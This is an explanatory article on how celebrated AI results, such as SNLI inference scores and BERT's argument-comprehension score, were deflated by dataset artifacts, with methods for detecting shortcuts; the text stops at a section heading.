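# How celebrated AI results were later deflated by artifact discoveries

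## What an artifact is and how one is detected

In machine learning, an artifact is an accidental feature of a dataset or test that lets a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass and no other photograph does. A program that detects grass will sort the collection perfectly even if it cannot recognise a cow. Several well-known AI results, in fields including language understanding, medical diagnosis and programming, turned out to depend partly or entirely on artifacts. Critics found some of these artifacts within days and others only after years.

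### Why a high score cannot settle the matter

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, not from hand-written rules. Its developers give it training data, such as correctly labelled photographs, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. They then score it on test data, which was not used in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a scoring rule that different groups use to compare their systems.

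Testing a model on new data reveals whether it has only memorised its training examples. This is much less effective at revealing artifacts, because developers usually collect one pool of examples and split it at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in the pool appears in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy case in which a small neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, which showed that it had learned position. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test,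 as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Scores on data from the original source therefore could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

Position in these pictures is a cue, a single feature that predicts the right answer for an irrelevant reason. The network learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on an artifact. An artifact is a property of the dataset, and a particular model may never learn a shortcut that uses it.

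Training rewards only correct labels, so nothing in it indicated that the network should use shape. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) reviews further reasons why models learn shortcuts. A cue may be easier to learn than the relevant features, or less noisy. The paper also separates shortcuts that reflect the real world from those introduced by data collection, using the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds do appear more often against water, but a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures comes from how the data were gathered. Collecting more pictures in the same way would not remove either cue.

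Some other terms recur in the literature on such failures:

- A confounder is a variable linked to both the input and the label, which creates a misleading association between them. If one hospital treats sicker patients and also stamps its own mark on its X-rays, the mark will predict illness. (Steinmann and colleagues note that many machine-learning papers use the word loosely, as a synonym for a shortcut.)
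- Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model through an error in preparing or splitting the data, as when two scans of the same patient land on opposite sides of the split.
- Contamination is leakage in which a language model's training data contained test questions or answers, for instance because the training text included a web page with an exam's answer key.
- AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.9, a pneumonia detector gives the sick patient the higher score in nine out of ten pairs of one sick and one healthy patient.

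The argument about random splits applies less directly to large language models, because they learn from huge collections of text and are often tested on benchmarks that have no training set. But they still take shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) documents leading models that reached correct answers on science benchmarks through invalid methods that bypassed the intended reasoning. Measures to block these shortcuts lowered accuracy by amounts that varied across models.

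### Clever Hans

Researchers often call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to add, read, work out dates and name musical notes. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made ordinary fraud seem unlikely. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched him perform and found no tricks.

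The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a longer investigation, from 13 October to 29 November 1904, in which his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports the results. Pfungst began with questions to which nobody present knew the answer. When he showed Hans a card with a numeral that no human could see, the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference.

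Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, and tests with large blinders showed that he needed to see it. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders were less clear because Hans strained to look around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Von Osten counted those 39 as trials without sight, so by his count the horse did not seem to need to see the questioner.

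Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. After asking a question, they bent forward a little, which started Hans tapping. When the taps reached the expected number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly, which stopped him. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted to 20, Hans tapped 20.

### The tanks and the weather

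A second cautionary tale is probably a legend. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the US army wanted a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network succeeded, even on photographs held back from training, but failed completely on a newly taken set. Eventually someone noticed that the original tank pictures came from a sunny day and the pictures of empty woods from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

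In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected retellings from several decades and looked for the source, but every chain of citations ended in another retelling. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs, whether the tanks stood in sun or cloud, and how anyone found the mistake. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman thought he had found the original military dataset, but he had to abandon the idea because the Dreyfus version was too early to have come from it. The Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold it in a book.

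The most likely source of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in Los Angeles. He recalled in a 2013 email that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone tested his suggestion. Branwen more tentatively links the talk to work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their system did recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and by Kanal's account it worked well enough for the army agency behind the project to classify the final reports. Their image processing also removed absolute brightness, so the system probably could not have made the mistake in the story. Branwen adds that such failures are rarer in practice than the story's popularity suggests, but documented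 cases are needed to settle that claim.

### Four ways to expose an artifact

Pfungst withheld information from the horse, watched closely for what it was reacting to, and produced the cue at will. Researchers now do much the same with models, and they also test the models on data from elsewhere.

The easiest way to detect an artifact is to remove a part of the input that the task should require. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the steps: choose the part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model on what remains, and test it. This model is called a partial-input baseline. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it is usually a hypothesis-only baseline, which is given only the second sentence. If such a model does much better than guessing,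 the dataset contains an artifact. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent stretches of speech recordings.

With large language models, researchers can skip the retraining. The toolkit in *BenchMarker* (2026) prompts three strong models to answer multiple-choice questions from the choices alone. Success is harder to interpret in this case, because a capable model may find the answer in more than one way, and what researchers can conclude depends on which way it used.

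A dataset can contain artifacts even if a model that sees only part of each input scores poorly. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting one code word in each sentence of a pair, so that only the combination gave away the label. A model that saw one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model that saw both could score perfectly from the code words alone. A standard inference dataset had a milder version of the same fault. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on it, and adding just the last noun of the missing sentence raised that to 74.6%, so one apparently useless word was enough to solve 15% of the examples that had looked hard.

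A good partial-input score also has a limit that critics have often overlooked. It shows that a cue is available, but not that a model given the whole input relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked examples that a crude model could already solve, then rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed while the sentence carrying the cue stayed the same. A model that relied on the cue alone would have kept giving the old answer. On 600 such examples, a full-input model mostly followed the change, with accuracy above 70% for nearly every kind of edit. The exception was the switch from "neutral" to "follows from", where accuracy was only 42%. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) is less reassuring. It reports further tests in which full-input models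 may still rely on the cue, depending on the task and the data, so each model has to be checked individually.

The direct way to check for an artifact is to change the suspected cue and keep the rest of the problem fixed. Researchers can balance the cue, so that it appears equally often with every answer, or reverse it, so that it points to the wrong one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did something similar with a benchmark in which an AI judge must find the step where another AI system went wrong. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. In one group of 311 logs, the system's written reasoning stopped exactly at the bad step in 310, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning scored 99.7%. Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels, which had been almost perfect,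 lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. Judges without that training, which had scored below 60%, lost at most 9. A simple classifier that had no information about where the reasoning stopped also lost 9 points, so the added text by itself explains little of the trained judges' drop.

This is strong evidence of reliance because the experimenter changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. But it tests only the cue the experimenter chose to change, so the judges that held steady may depend on a different one.

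Testing a model on data from another source can reveal an artifact that nobody suspected, because accidental features of one collection tend not to recur in another. In medicine this is called external validation, and the test cases come from a source, such as another hospital, that supplied none of the training data. A drop in the score does not reveal its cause, however. The new cases may be harder, or the people who labelled them may have used different standards. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found in 2011, in figures that Branwen quotes, that the score of a car detector trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% on another. That is a large loss, but much of what the detector had learned evidently carried over. A steady score does not prove that there is no artifact, because both sources may share it.

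The remaining method is to inspect which parts of the input the model uses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both scored very well on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. It divided each classifier's output score among the pixels of the image and showed the result as a heatmap. For horses, one classifier's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag that nobody had noticed.

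Feng and colleagues warn that interpretation methods only approximate what a model does. This applies to heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifiers by altering the images. When they cut out the tag, the second classifier became much less confident in the label "horse", while the first classifier's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the second classifier changed its answer from car to horse. Only the second classifier depended on the tag, although the same tag had appeared in the data for both. The first classifier relied on a different artifact, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups.

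### Dating a correction

Three questions apply to every case: how long the artifact went unnoticed, who found it, and what changed afterwards. The correction lag is the time from the first public version of a result to the first public demonstration of its artifact. Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, count for both. Suppose a team posts a preprint in March 2020, a journal publishes it that September, critics post their demonstration in January 2021, and the journal retracts the paper in 2023. The correction lag is ten months. Retractions and formal retirements of benchmarks get separate dates because they show how fast an institution acted, not how fast anyone found the fault. A suspicion does not count as a demonstration, so Fredkin's remark about the tanks would not have ended the lag even if he was right, because he had shown nothing.

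## Natural language inference: labels predicted from one sentence

The hypothesis-only baseline became well known through the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset. In the spring of 2018, three groups of researchers reported models that read only the second sentence of each SNLI pair and still chose the right label about twice as often as guessing would. These results showed that the dataset contained artifacts, but it was harder to determine whether models that read both sentences had relied on them.

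### The task and the dataset

Natural language inference is the task of classifying how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if neither is the case. In SNLI, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A premise about a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping". "An older and younger man smiling" is neutral towards a hypothesis in which the two men laugh at cats playing on the floor.

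Researchers valued the task because many questions about meaning can be rephrased as questions about what follows from what, but they had too little data to train neural networks on it. The standard hand-labelled sets each held fewer than a thousand examples. A newer set, SICK, had 4,500 training pairs, but Bowman, Angeli and colleagues objected in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) that its partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns. They instead had about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, write sentences. Each worker saw captions of photographs but not the photographs, and for each caption wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The captions became the premises and the workers' sentences the hypotheses.

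The result was 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times more than any comparable dataset. The three labels were almost equally common, so a program that always gave the most common one would score only 34.3% on the test set. As a quality check, four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of them. This was good evidence that the labels were correct, but it did not test whether someone could guess a label without the premise, because the checkers always saw both sentences.

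In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2023) interviewed his former doctoral student Samuel Bowman, SNLI's lead author, about how the project began. Bowman recalled that they first discussed collecting 10,000 to 50,000 examples, until a lead at Google brought enough money for half a million. Collecting nearly all of them took eight to ten weeks. Potts said the paper was the first to win the best-dataset award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. He added that many early papers on attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, used SNLI.

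Scores also rose fast. The best model in the original paper reached 78.2%. The leaderboard on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists scores of up to 89.1% for papers from 2017 and 93.1% for the top entry, from 2021. An individual worker's label had matched the consensus label 89.0% of the time, so by this measure the models had caught up with people.

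### Reading only the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (March 2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses and labels, without the premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that registers which words and adjacent word pairs occur in a sentence but otherwise ignores word order. The classifier labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly. The best model in the original SNLI paper, which was given both sentences, scored only 11 percentage points higher.

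They ran the same test on MultiNLI, a successor dataset that Bowman had built with Adina Williams and others at New York University. Its premises came from ten kinds of English, such as news articles and phone calls. The "matched" test set used the same kinds of text as the training data, and the "mismatched" test set used others. FastText scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for always guessing the most common label.

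To find the words that gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{label})}$$

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. An unrelated word therefore has a PMI of zero. With three equally common labels, the highest possible value is log 3, for a word that occurs with only one label. The researchers first added 100 to the raw counts so that a word that happened to occur five times, always in contradictions, would not top the list.

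The words that stood out for entailment were general ones, such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and "least", as in "at least". Workers had apparently taken a caption about a dog or a guitar and made it vaguer. Neutral hypotheses added details, with words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions had "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many photographs showed dogs. None of these words was common. Even the most frequent of the top five contradiction words in SNLI appeared in only 3.2% of contradictions, so fastText must have drawn on many small cues.

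Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have produced entailments just by deleting words from the premise. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

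Workers paid by the task had an incentive to fall into routines like these, and the instructions may have suggested some of them. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. The true sentence given for it was "There are animals outdoors", which drops the number and uses two of the telltale words. The sentence that might be true had puppies running "to catch a stick", a purpose clause like those in many neutral hypotheses. The false sentence put the pets on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues thought these examples had probably primed the workers, but they did not repeat the collection with different ones.

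They then used fastText to divide the test sets. Examples that it had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone went into an Easy set and the rest into a Hard set. Three of the strongest models of the time, all trained on full pairs, did far worse on the Hard examples:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
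| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the Easy examples from the training data may not fix the problem. If you remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Models also learn true things from Easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. The individual examples are correct, but the cues are unevenly distributed across the labels, so Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing them.

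### Other datasets

In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Tsuchiya (2018) reached the same result on SNLI with an even simpler method. Naive Bayes, which combines each word's label statistics as if the words were independent, scored 63.3% from the hypotheses alone. On SICK, the dataset whose construction Bowman and colleagues had criticised, it scored 56.7%, exactly the share of the most common label. Both datasets describe everyday photographs in similar vocabulary. The main difference is that SICK's makers derived its sentences by rule, which Tsuchiya suspected was why it lacked SNLI's cues.

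In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets with a neural network that read only the hypothesis. On six of them, the network clearly did better than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
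| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Written by workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SciTail | Paired automatically, labelled by people | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Paired automatically, labelled by people | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Paired automatically, labelled by people | 85.3% | 85.3% |
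| SICK | Paired automatically, labelled by people | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Paired automatically, labelled by people | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The two datasets with worker-written hypotheses had the largest gains relative to guessing the most common label, with SNLI's score doubling. Poliak and colleagues were reluctant to blame the method of construction itself, because only some of the other datasets showed gains. In SNLI they found much the same giveaway words as Gururangan and colleagues. In their count, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping".

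In FN+ the cue was bad grammar. Its makers had produced false hypotheses by swapping in wrong words, which yielded sentences like "That is the way the system creations". In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses their model had correctly classified as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly classified as not entailed.

On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result of 80.6%, but many SPR hypotheses say that a participant in an event was aware or sentient. Knowing what experts and campaigns are is enough to accept "Experts were sentient" and reject "The campaign was sentient" without seeing a premise. Poliak and colleagues did not consider such answers strictly wrong as language understanding, although answering this way does not test inference from a premise. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come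 from knowledge of the world or from an accident of data collection, and one has to read the examples to tell which.

### Who noticed, and when

A student found the effect in SNLI before any of the three groups did. Poliak and colleagues credit the unpublished student project with discovering it independently. In *Natural Language Inference*, his slides for a Stanford course he taught, Potts names the student as Leonid Keselman and dates the project to 2016. Potts co-authored the SNLI paper, so at least one of the dataset's makers probably knew of the result well before 2018.

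In 2017 Roy Schwartz and colleagues had already matched the best results on a story-completion test with a model that used only the style of the two candidate endings and ignored the story. Poliak and colleagues name this result as an inspiration. Schwartz then co-wrote the 2018 critique of SNLI with Bowman, who had led the dataset's creation.

Bowman and colleagues could have found the artifact in 2015. Their word-based classifier took six kinds of input, including the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. They removed some of the inputs to see what each contributed, but did not report results from the hypothesis words alone.

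Bowman told Potts in 2023 that he had worried in 2016 about how uniform SNLI was, because almost all of it seemed to be about people with children or dogs on a beach or in a park. He thought that models could memorise facts, such as that a dog and a Frisbee imply "outdoors", and that "all of these heuristics added up to working pretty well". This was close to the truth, but the shortcut he had in mind linked the two sentences, and he was looking for the fault in the subject matter. He and his colleagues therefore built MultiNLI from many kinds of text and kept some kinds out of the training data.

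To his surprise, models did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds of text as on the familiar ones, and he said he still did not know why. The hypothesis-only scores may partly explain this. FastText also did almost equally well on the matched and mismatched test sets, so most of the cues did not depend on the kind of text. They came from how workers write when asked for a true, a possible and a false sentence, and the instructions for MultiNLI were very similar to those for SNLI.

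The SNLI paper first appeared online on 21 August 2015, so the correction lag was just over two and a half years if measured to the paper by Gururangan and colleagues. If Keselman's project was online in 2016, the lag was at most sixteen months, but few people would have seen the project.

Researchers kept using both datasets after the critique. The SNLI leaderboard page added a link to the Hard examples but continued to rank models by their scores on the full test set. *Lost in Inference* (2024) includes both datasets among its benchmarks for large language models.

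### Did the full models take the shortcut?

Gururangan and colleagues concluded, mainly from the gap between Easy and Hard scores, that the models of 2018 relied heavily on artifacts. The gap better supports the weaker conclusion that they relied partly on artifacts. FastText scores zero on the Hard set by construction, since the set consists of its mistakes, and a model using only the same cues would do about as badly. DIIN scored 72.7% there, so it must have used other information, most obviously the premise. The cues in Hard examples often point to the wrong label, which probably explains some of the 20-point gap. But Hard examples may also be harder in themselves, for instance because their wording is unusual or their labels are doubtful.

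Tsuchiya tried a more direct test on two neural networks trained on full pairs, replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for "unknown word". On the examples that Naive Bayes had solved from the hypothesis alone, one network's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 66.0% and the other's from 90.1% to 56.7%. Tsuchiya stressed that both still did much better than chance, and concluded that they were not doing inference at all on these examples. The drops of 22 and 33 points suggest otherwise, because a network that ignored the premise would have lost no accuracy. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* also points out a technical problem with tests of this type. The networks were never given a blanked-out premise in training, so their answers may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as any tendency to use or ignore premises.

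Srikanth and Rudinger set out to fill this gap in 2022 by rewriting premises. In one example, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis true.

RoBERTa, a language model that had been trained further on SNLI, got about 73% of the edited SNLI examples right on average. A bag-of-words model that also saw both sentences got 16%, well below the one in three expected from guessing, because it kept following the old cues. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise, but it scored 91% on SNLI's ordinary test set, so the edits lowered its accuracy, and the cues may be part of the reason. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which seems about right.

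RoBERTa's success, however, does not show that the older models Gururangan and colleagues tested in 2018 used premises equally well. RoBERTa had learned from a vast amount of general text before it ever saw SNLI, and the older models had no comparable training. A reader can accept both papers' conclusions, that the early scores were inflated and that a stronger model later learned the task reasonably well from the same flawed data.

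The 2023 study of attentiveness tested more models and datasets but made a cruder change, replacing each premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" ought to change its answer. Models did so in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset, but in 46.9% to 81.8% on MultiNLI. RoBERTa, at the size Srikanth and Rudinger had used, changed its answer 73.4% of the time, so it kept its answer in roughly a quarter of cases despite the irrelevant premise.

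A high partial-input score did not reliably predict this behaviour. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, models that saw only part of the input did very well, but models that saw all of it changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the input changed. The problem could also be fixed on MultiNLI by adding mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data. This raised T5-large's score on the swapping test from 71.5% to 99.7%, but its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so the benchmark score alone would not have distinguished the two versions.

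The study left out SNLI because its captions are so alike that two random sentences often seem to describe the same man or the same dog. When the researchers checked 50 swapped pairs, only 70% were really neutral.

They also describe a shortcut that their test would miss. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words would pass almost perfectly, because random pairs share few words. A hypothesis-only baseline would miss this shortcut too, because detecting the overlap requires both sentences. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with their planted code words. SICK is a real example. It passes the hypothesis-only test, but Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which word overlap between its sentences strongly predicted the label.

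Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test for such shortcuts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) and named it HANS, after the horse. The test has 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but in half of them the hypothesis does not follow. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Other pairs test for narrower versions of this shortcut, in which a model accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise (wrongly inferring "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced") or any complete clause inside it.

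McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then among the best language models. All four were nearly perfect on the pairs where the hypothesis did follow. On the others, where guessing would give 50%, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than any hypothesis-only score, because these models saw both sentences and still made the errors that the shortcut would produce. The rule usually worked on the training data, because the pattern that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI, where hypotheses made up entirely of the premise's words were almost always entailments, also held in MultiNLI.

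The hypothesis-only score is best read as a lower bound on how accurately labels can be predicted from the second sentence alone. On SNLI it rose from 63.3% with Naive Bayes to 67.0% with fastText and about 70% with RoBERTa, since stronger models find more cues. Subtracting it from a full model's score does not measure real understanding, because the full model may still use the premise to answer an Easy example.

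### When language models write the hypotheses

Researchers now often use language models to write data that they once paid crowd workers to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers, along with a third of the training captions, and obtained about 134,000 training pairs from each model. They excluded a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample.

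The artifacts were worse in the model-written data. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 86% on Mistral's data, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, an extended report on the same experiments, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) add that a simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% on each model-written set but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI.

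The models had habits similar to the workers' but repeated themselves more. Workers often wrote contradictions about people sleeping, while GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones (72%), so GPT-4's hypotheses contained many of the same cues.

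Proebsting and Poliak think the models more likely picked up words from the prompt than copied from SNLI, which had been public for years. They found little overlap in wording between the models' hypotheses and the human ones for the same captions, and reading thousands of examples turned up no disguised paraphrases. "There", from the prompt's "There are animals outdoors", was a strong sign of entailment in the GPT-4 and Mistral data, "catch" was a sign of neutral in Llama's, and "couch" was a sign of contradiction in Mistral's. This lends some support to the suspicion that the dog example had also influenced the human workers, although language models are known to copy from their prompts and people may do so less.

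These results come from the raw output of three 2023 models given one prompt, and many researchers filter such data before using it. But checking that the labels are correct would not be enough. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in their sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI, yet GPT-4's dataset was the easiest of all to solve without the premise.

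## Argument comprehension: BERT and the word "not"

SNLI had been public for more than two years before anyone published its artifact. There was no such delay with a smaller test of reasoning about arguments. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) both reported a near-human score for BERT and attributed it to an artifact. The organisers of a competition had described the artifact a year earlier and suggested a way to remove it.

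### Finding the missing assumption

Most arguments leave an assumption unstated. Suppose someone claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly, on the grounds that people can choose not to use it. The argument works only if other search engines are real alternatives. Argumentation theorists use the word "warrant" for an assumption that connects a reason to a claim.

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a system reads a claim and a reason and picks the correct warrant from two candidates. For the Google argument, the correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. If they all did, people who tried to avoid Google would end up there anyway, and the same reason would support the opposite claim, that Google is a harmful monopoly. In every question, the wrong warrant, called the alternative, is meant to link the same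 reason to the opposite claim.

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018; preprint August 2017) built the questions in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* from readers' comments on 188 online debates in the *New York Times*. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk did most of the writing, starting with the wrong warrant. Given a reason, a worker had to explain how it could support the opposite of the commenter's claim. Workers then changed that explanation as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. The smallest change that reverses a sentence is often to add "not", so negations were more common in the correct warrants.

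The whole process cost about $6,000 and produced 1,970 questions. The 1,210 training questions came from debates held from 2011 to 2015, the 316 development questions (used for tuning models) from 2016 debates, and the 444 test questions from 2017 debates. To see how hard the task was for people, Habernal and colleagues had 173 participants answer ten test questions each. They averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning or logic averaged 90.9%. The best neural network in the paper scored 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

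One of the paper's baselines, a simple language model, already used a side effect of the writing procedure. It estimated how probable the wording of each warrant was, without using the rest of the argument. Habernal and colleagues had it choose the less probable warrant, because a sentence made by editing another might read slightly worse. This got 61.7% of the development questions right, close to the best network's 63.8%, but only 50.0% of the test questions. In hindsight, the development score was a warning, since a program given only the warrants should not have beaten chance.

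### The 2018 competition

The dataset then became the basis of a public competition at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 21 systems. The winner, GIST, scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%. Only the top three did significantly better than a random baseline. GIST had an advantage because its developers had first trained part of it on SNLI and MultiNLI.

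The organisers also read the 32 test questions that all 21 systems had solved and the 13 that none had. In the 32, the correct warrant contained a negation such as "not", "don't" or "can't", while in the 13 the negation tended to be in the wrong warrant. One of the 13 had the same claim and reason as the Google question above, but different warrants. Its correct warrant was that people can opt out of being indexed by the search engine, and its wrong one was that they cannot. A system that always picks the warrant with the negation gets the question about redirects right and this one wrong.

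In the same report, Habernal and colleagues proposed doubling the test set as a remedy, by adding a copy of each question with the opposite claim and the answers switched, but they did not carry this out.

Niven and Kao had entered the competition and come fourth, with 59.0%. Their system description, *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), includes a version of the model that ignored the claim and lost little accuracy. This was odd because the claim determines the answer, and they noted that the model might not be learning the intended task.

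### BERT's score

In 2019 Niven and Kao trained BERT on ARCT's 1,210 training questions 20 times, each with a different random starting point, because BERT's results are erratic on such small datasets. Five of the runs failed to learn anything useful. The median run scored 71.2% on the test set and the best scored 77.0%, less than three percentage points below the human average.

The comparison favored BERT because it set the best of 20 runs, chosen by its score on the test questions, against the average human score. BERT's median score was no better than GIST's from the year before. Niven and Kao also describe the 79.8% as the score of "untrained" people, but in the dataset paper it is the average for all 173 participants, including those with training in logic. People with no training presumably scored somewhat lower, which would put BERT's best run even closer to them.

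Niven and Kao did not believe the result, because BERT had no obvious source for the facts that the questions require, such as how redirects between search engines relate to monopoly. They looked at the questions that were easy for BERT and saw the same pattern that the competition's organisers had seen.

### How much the word "not" is worth

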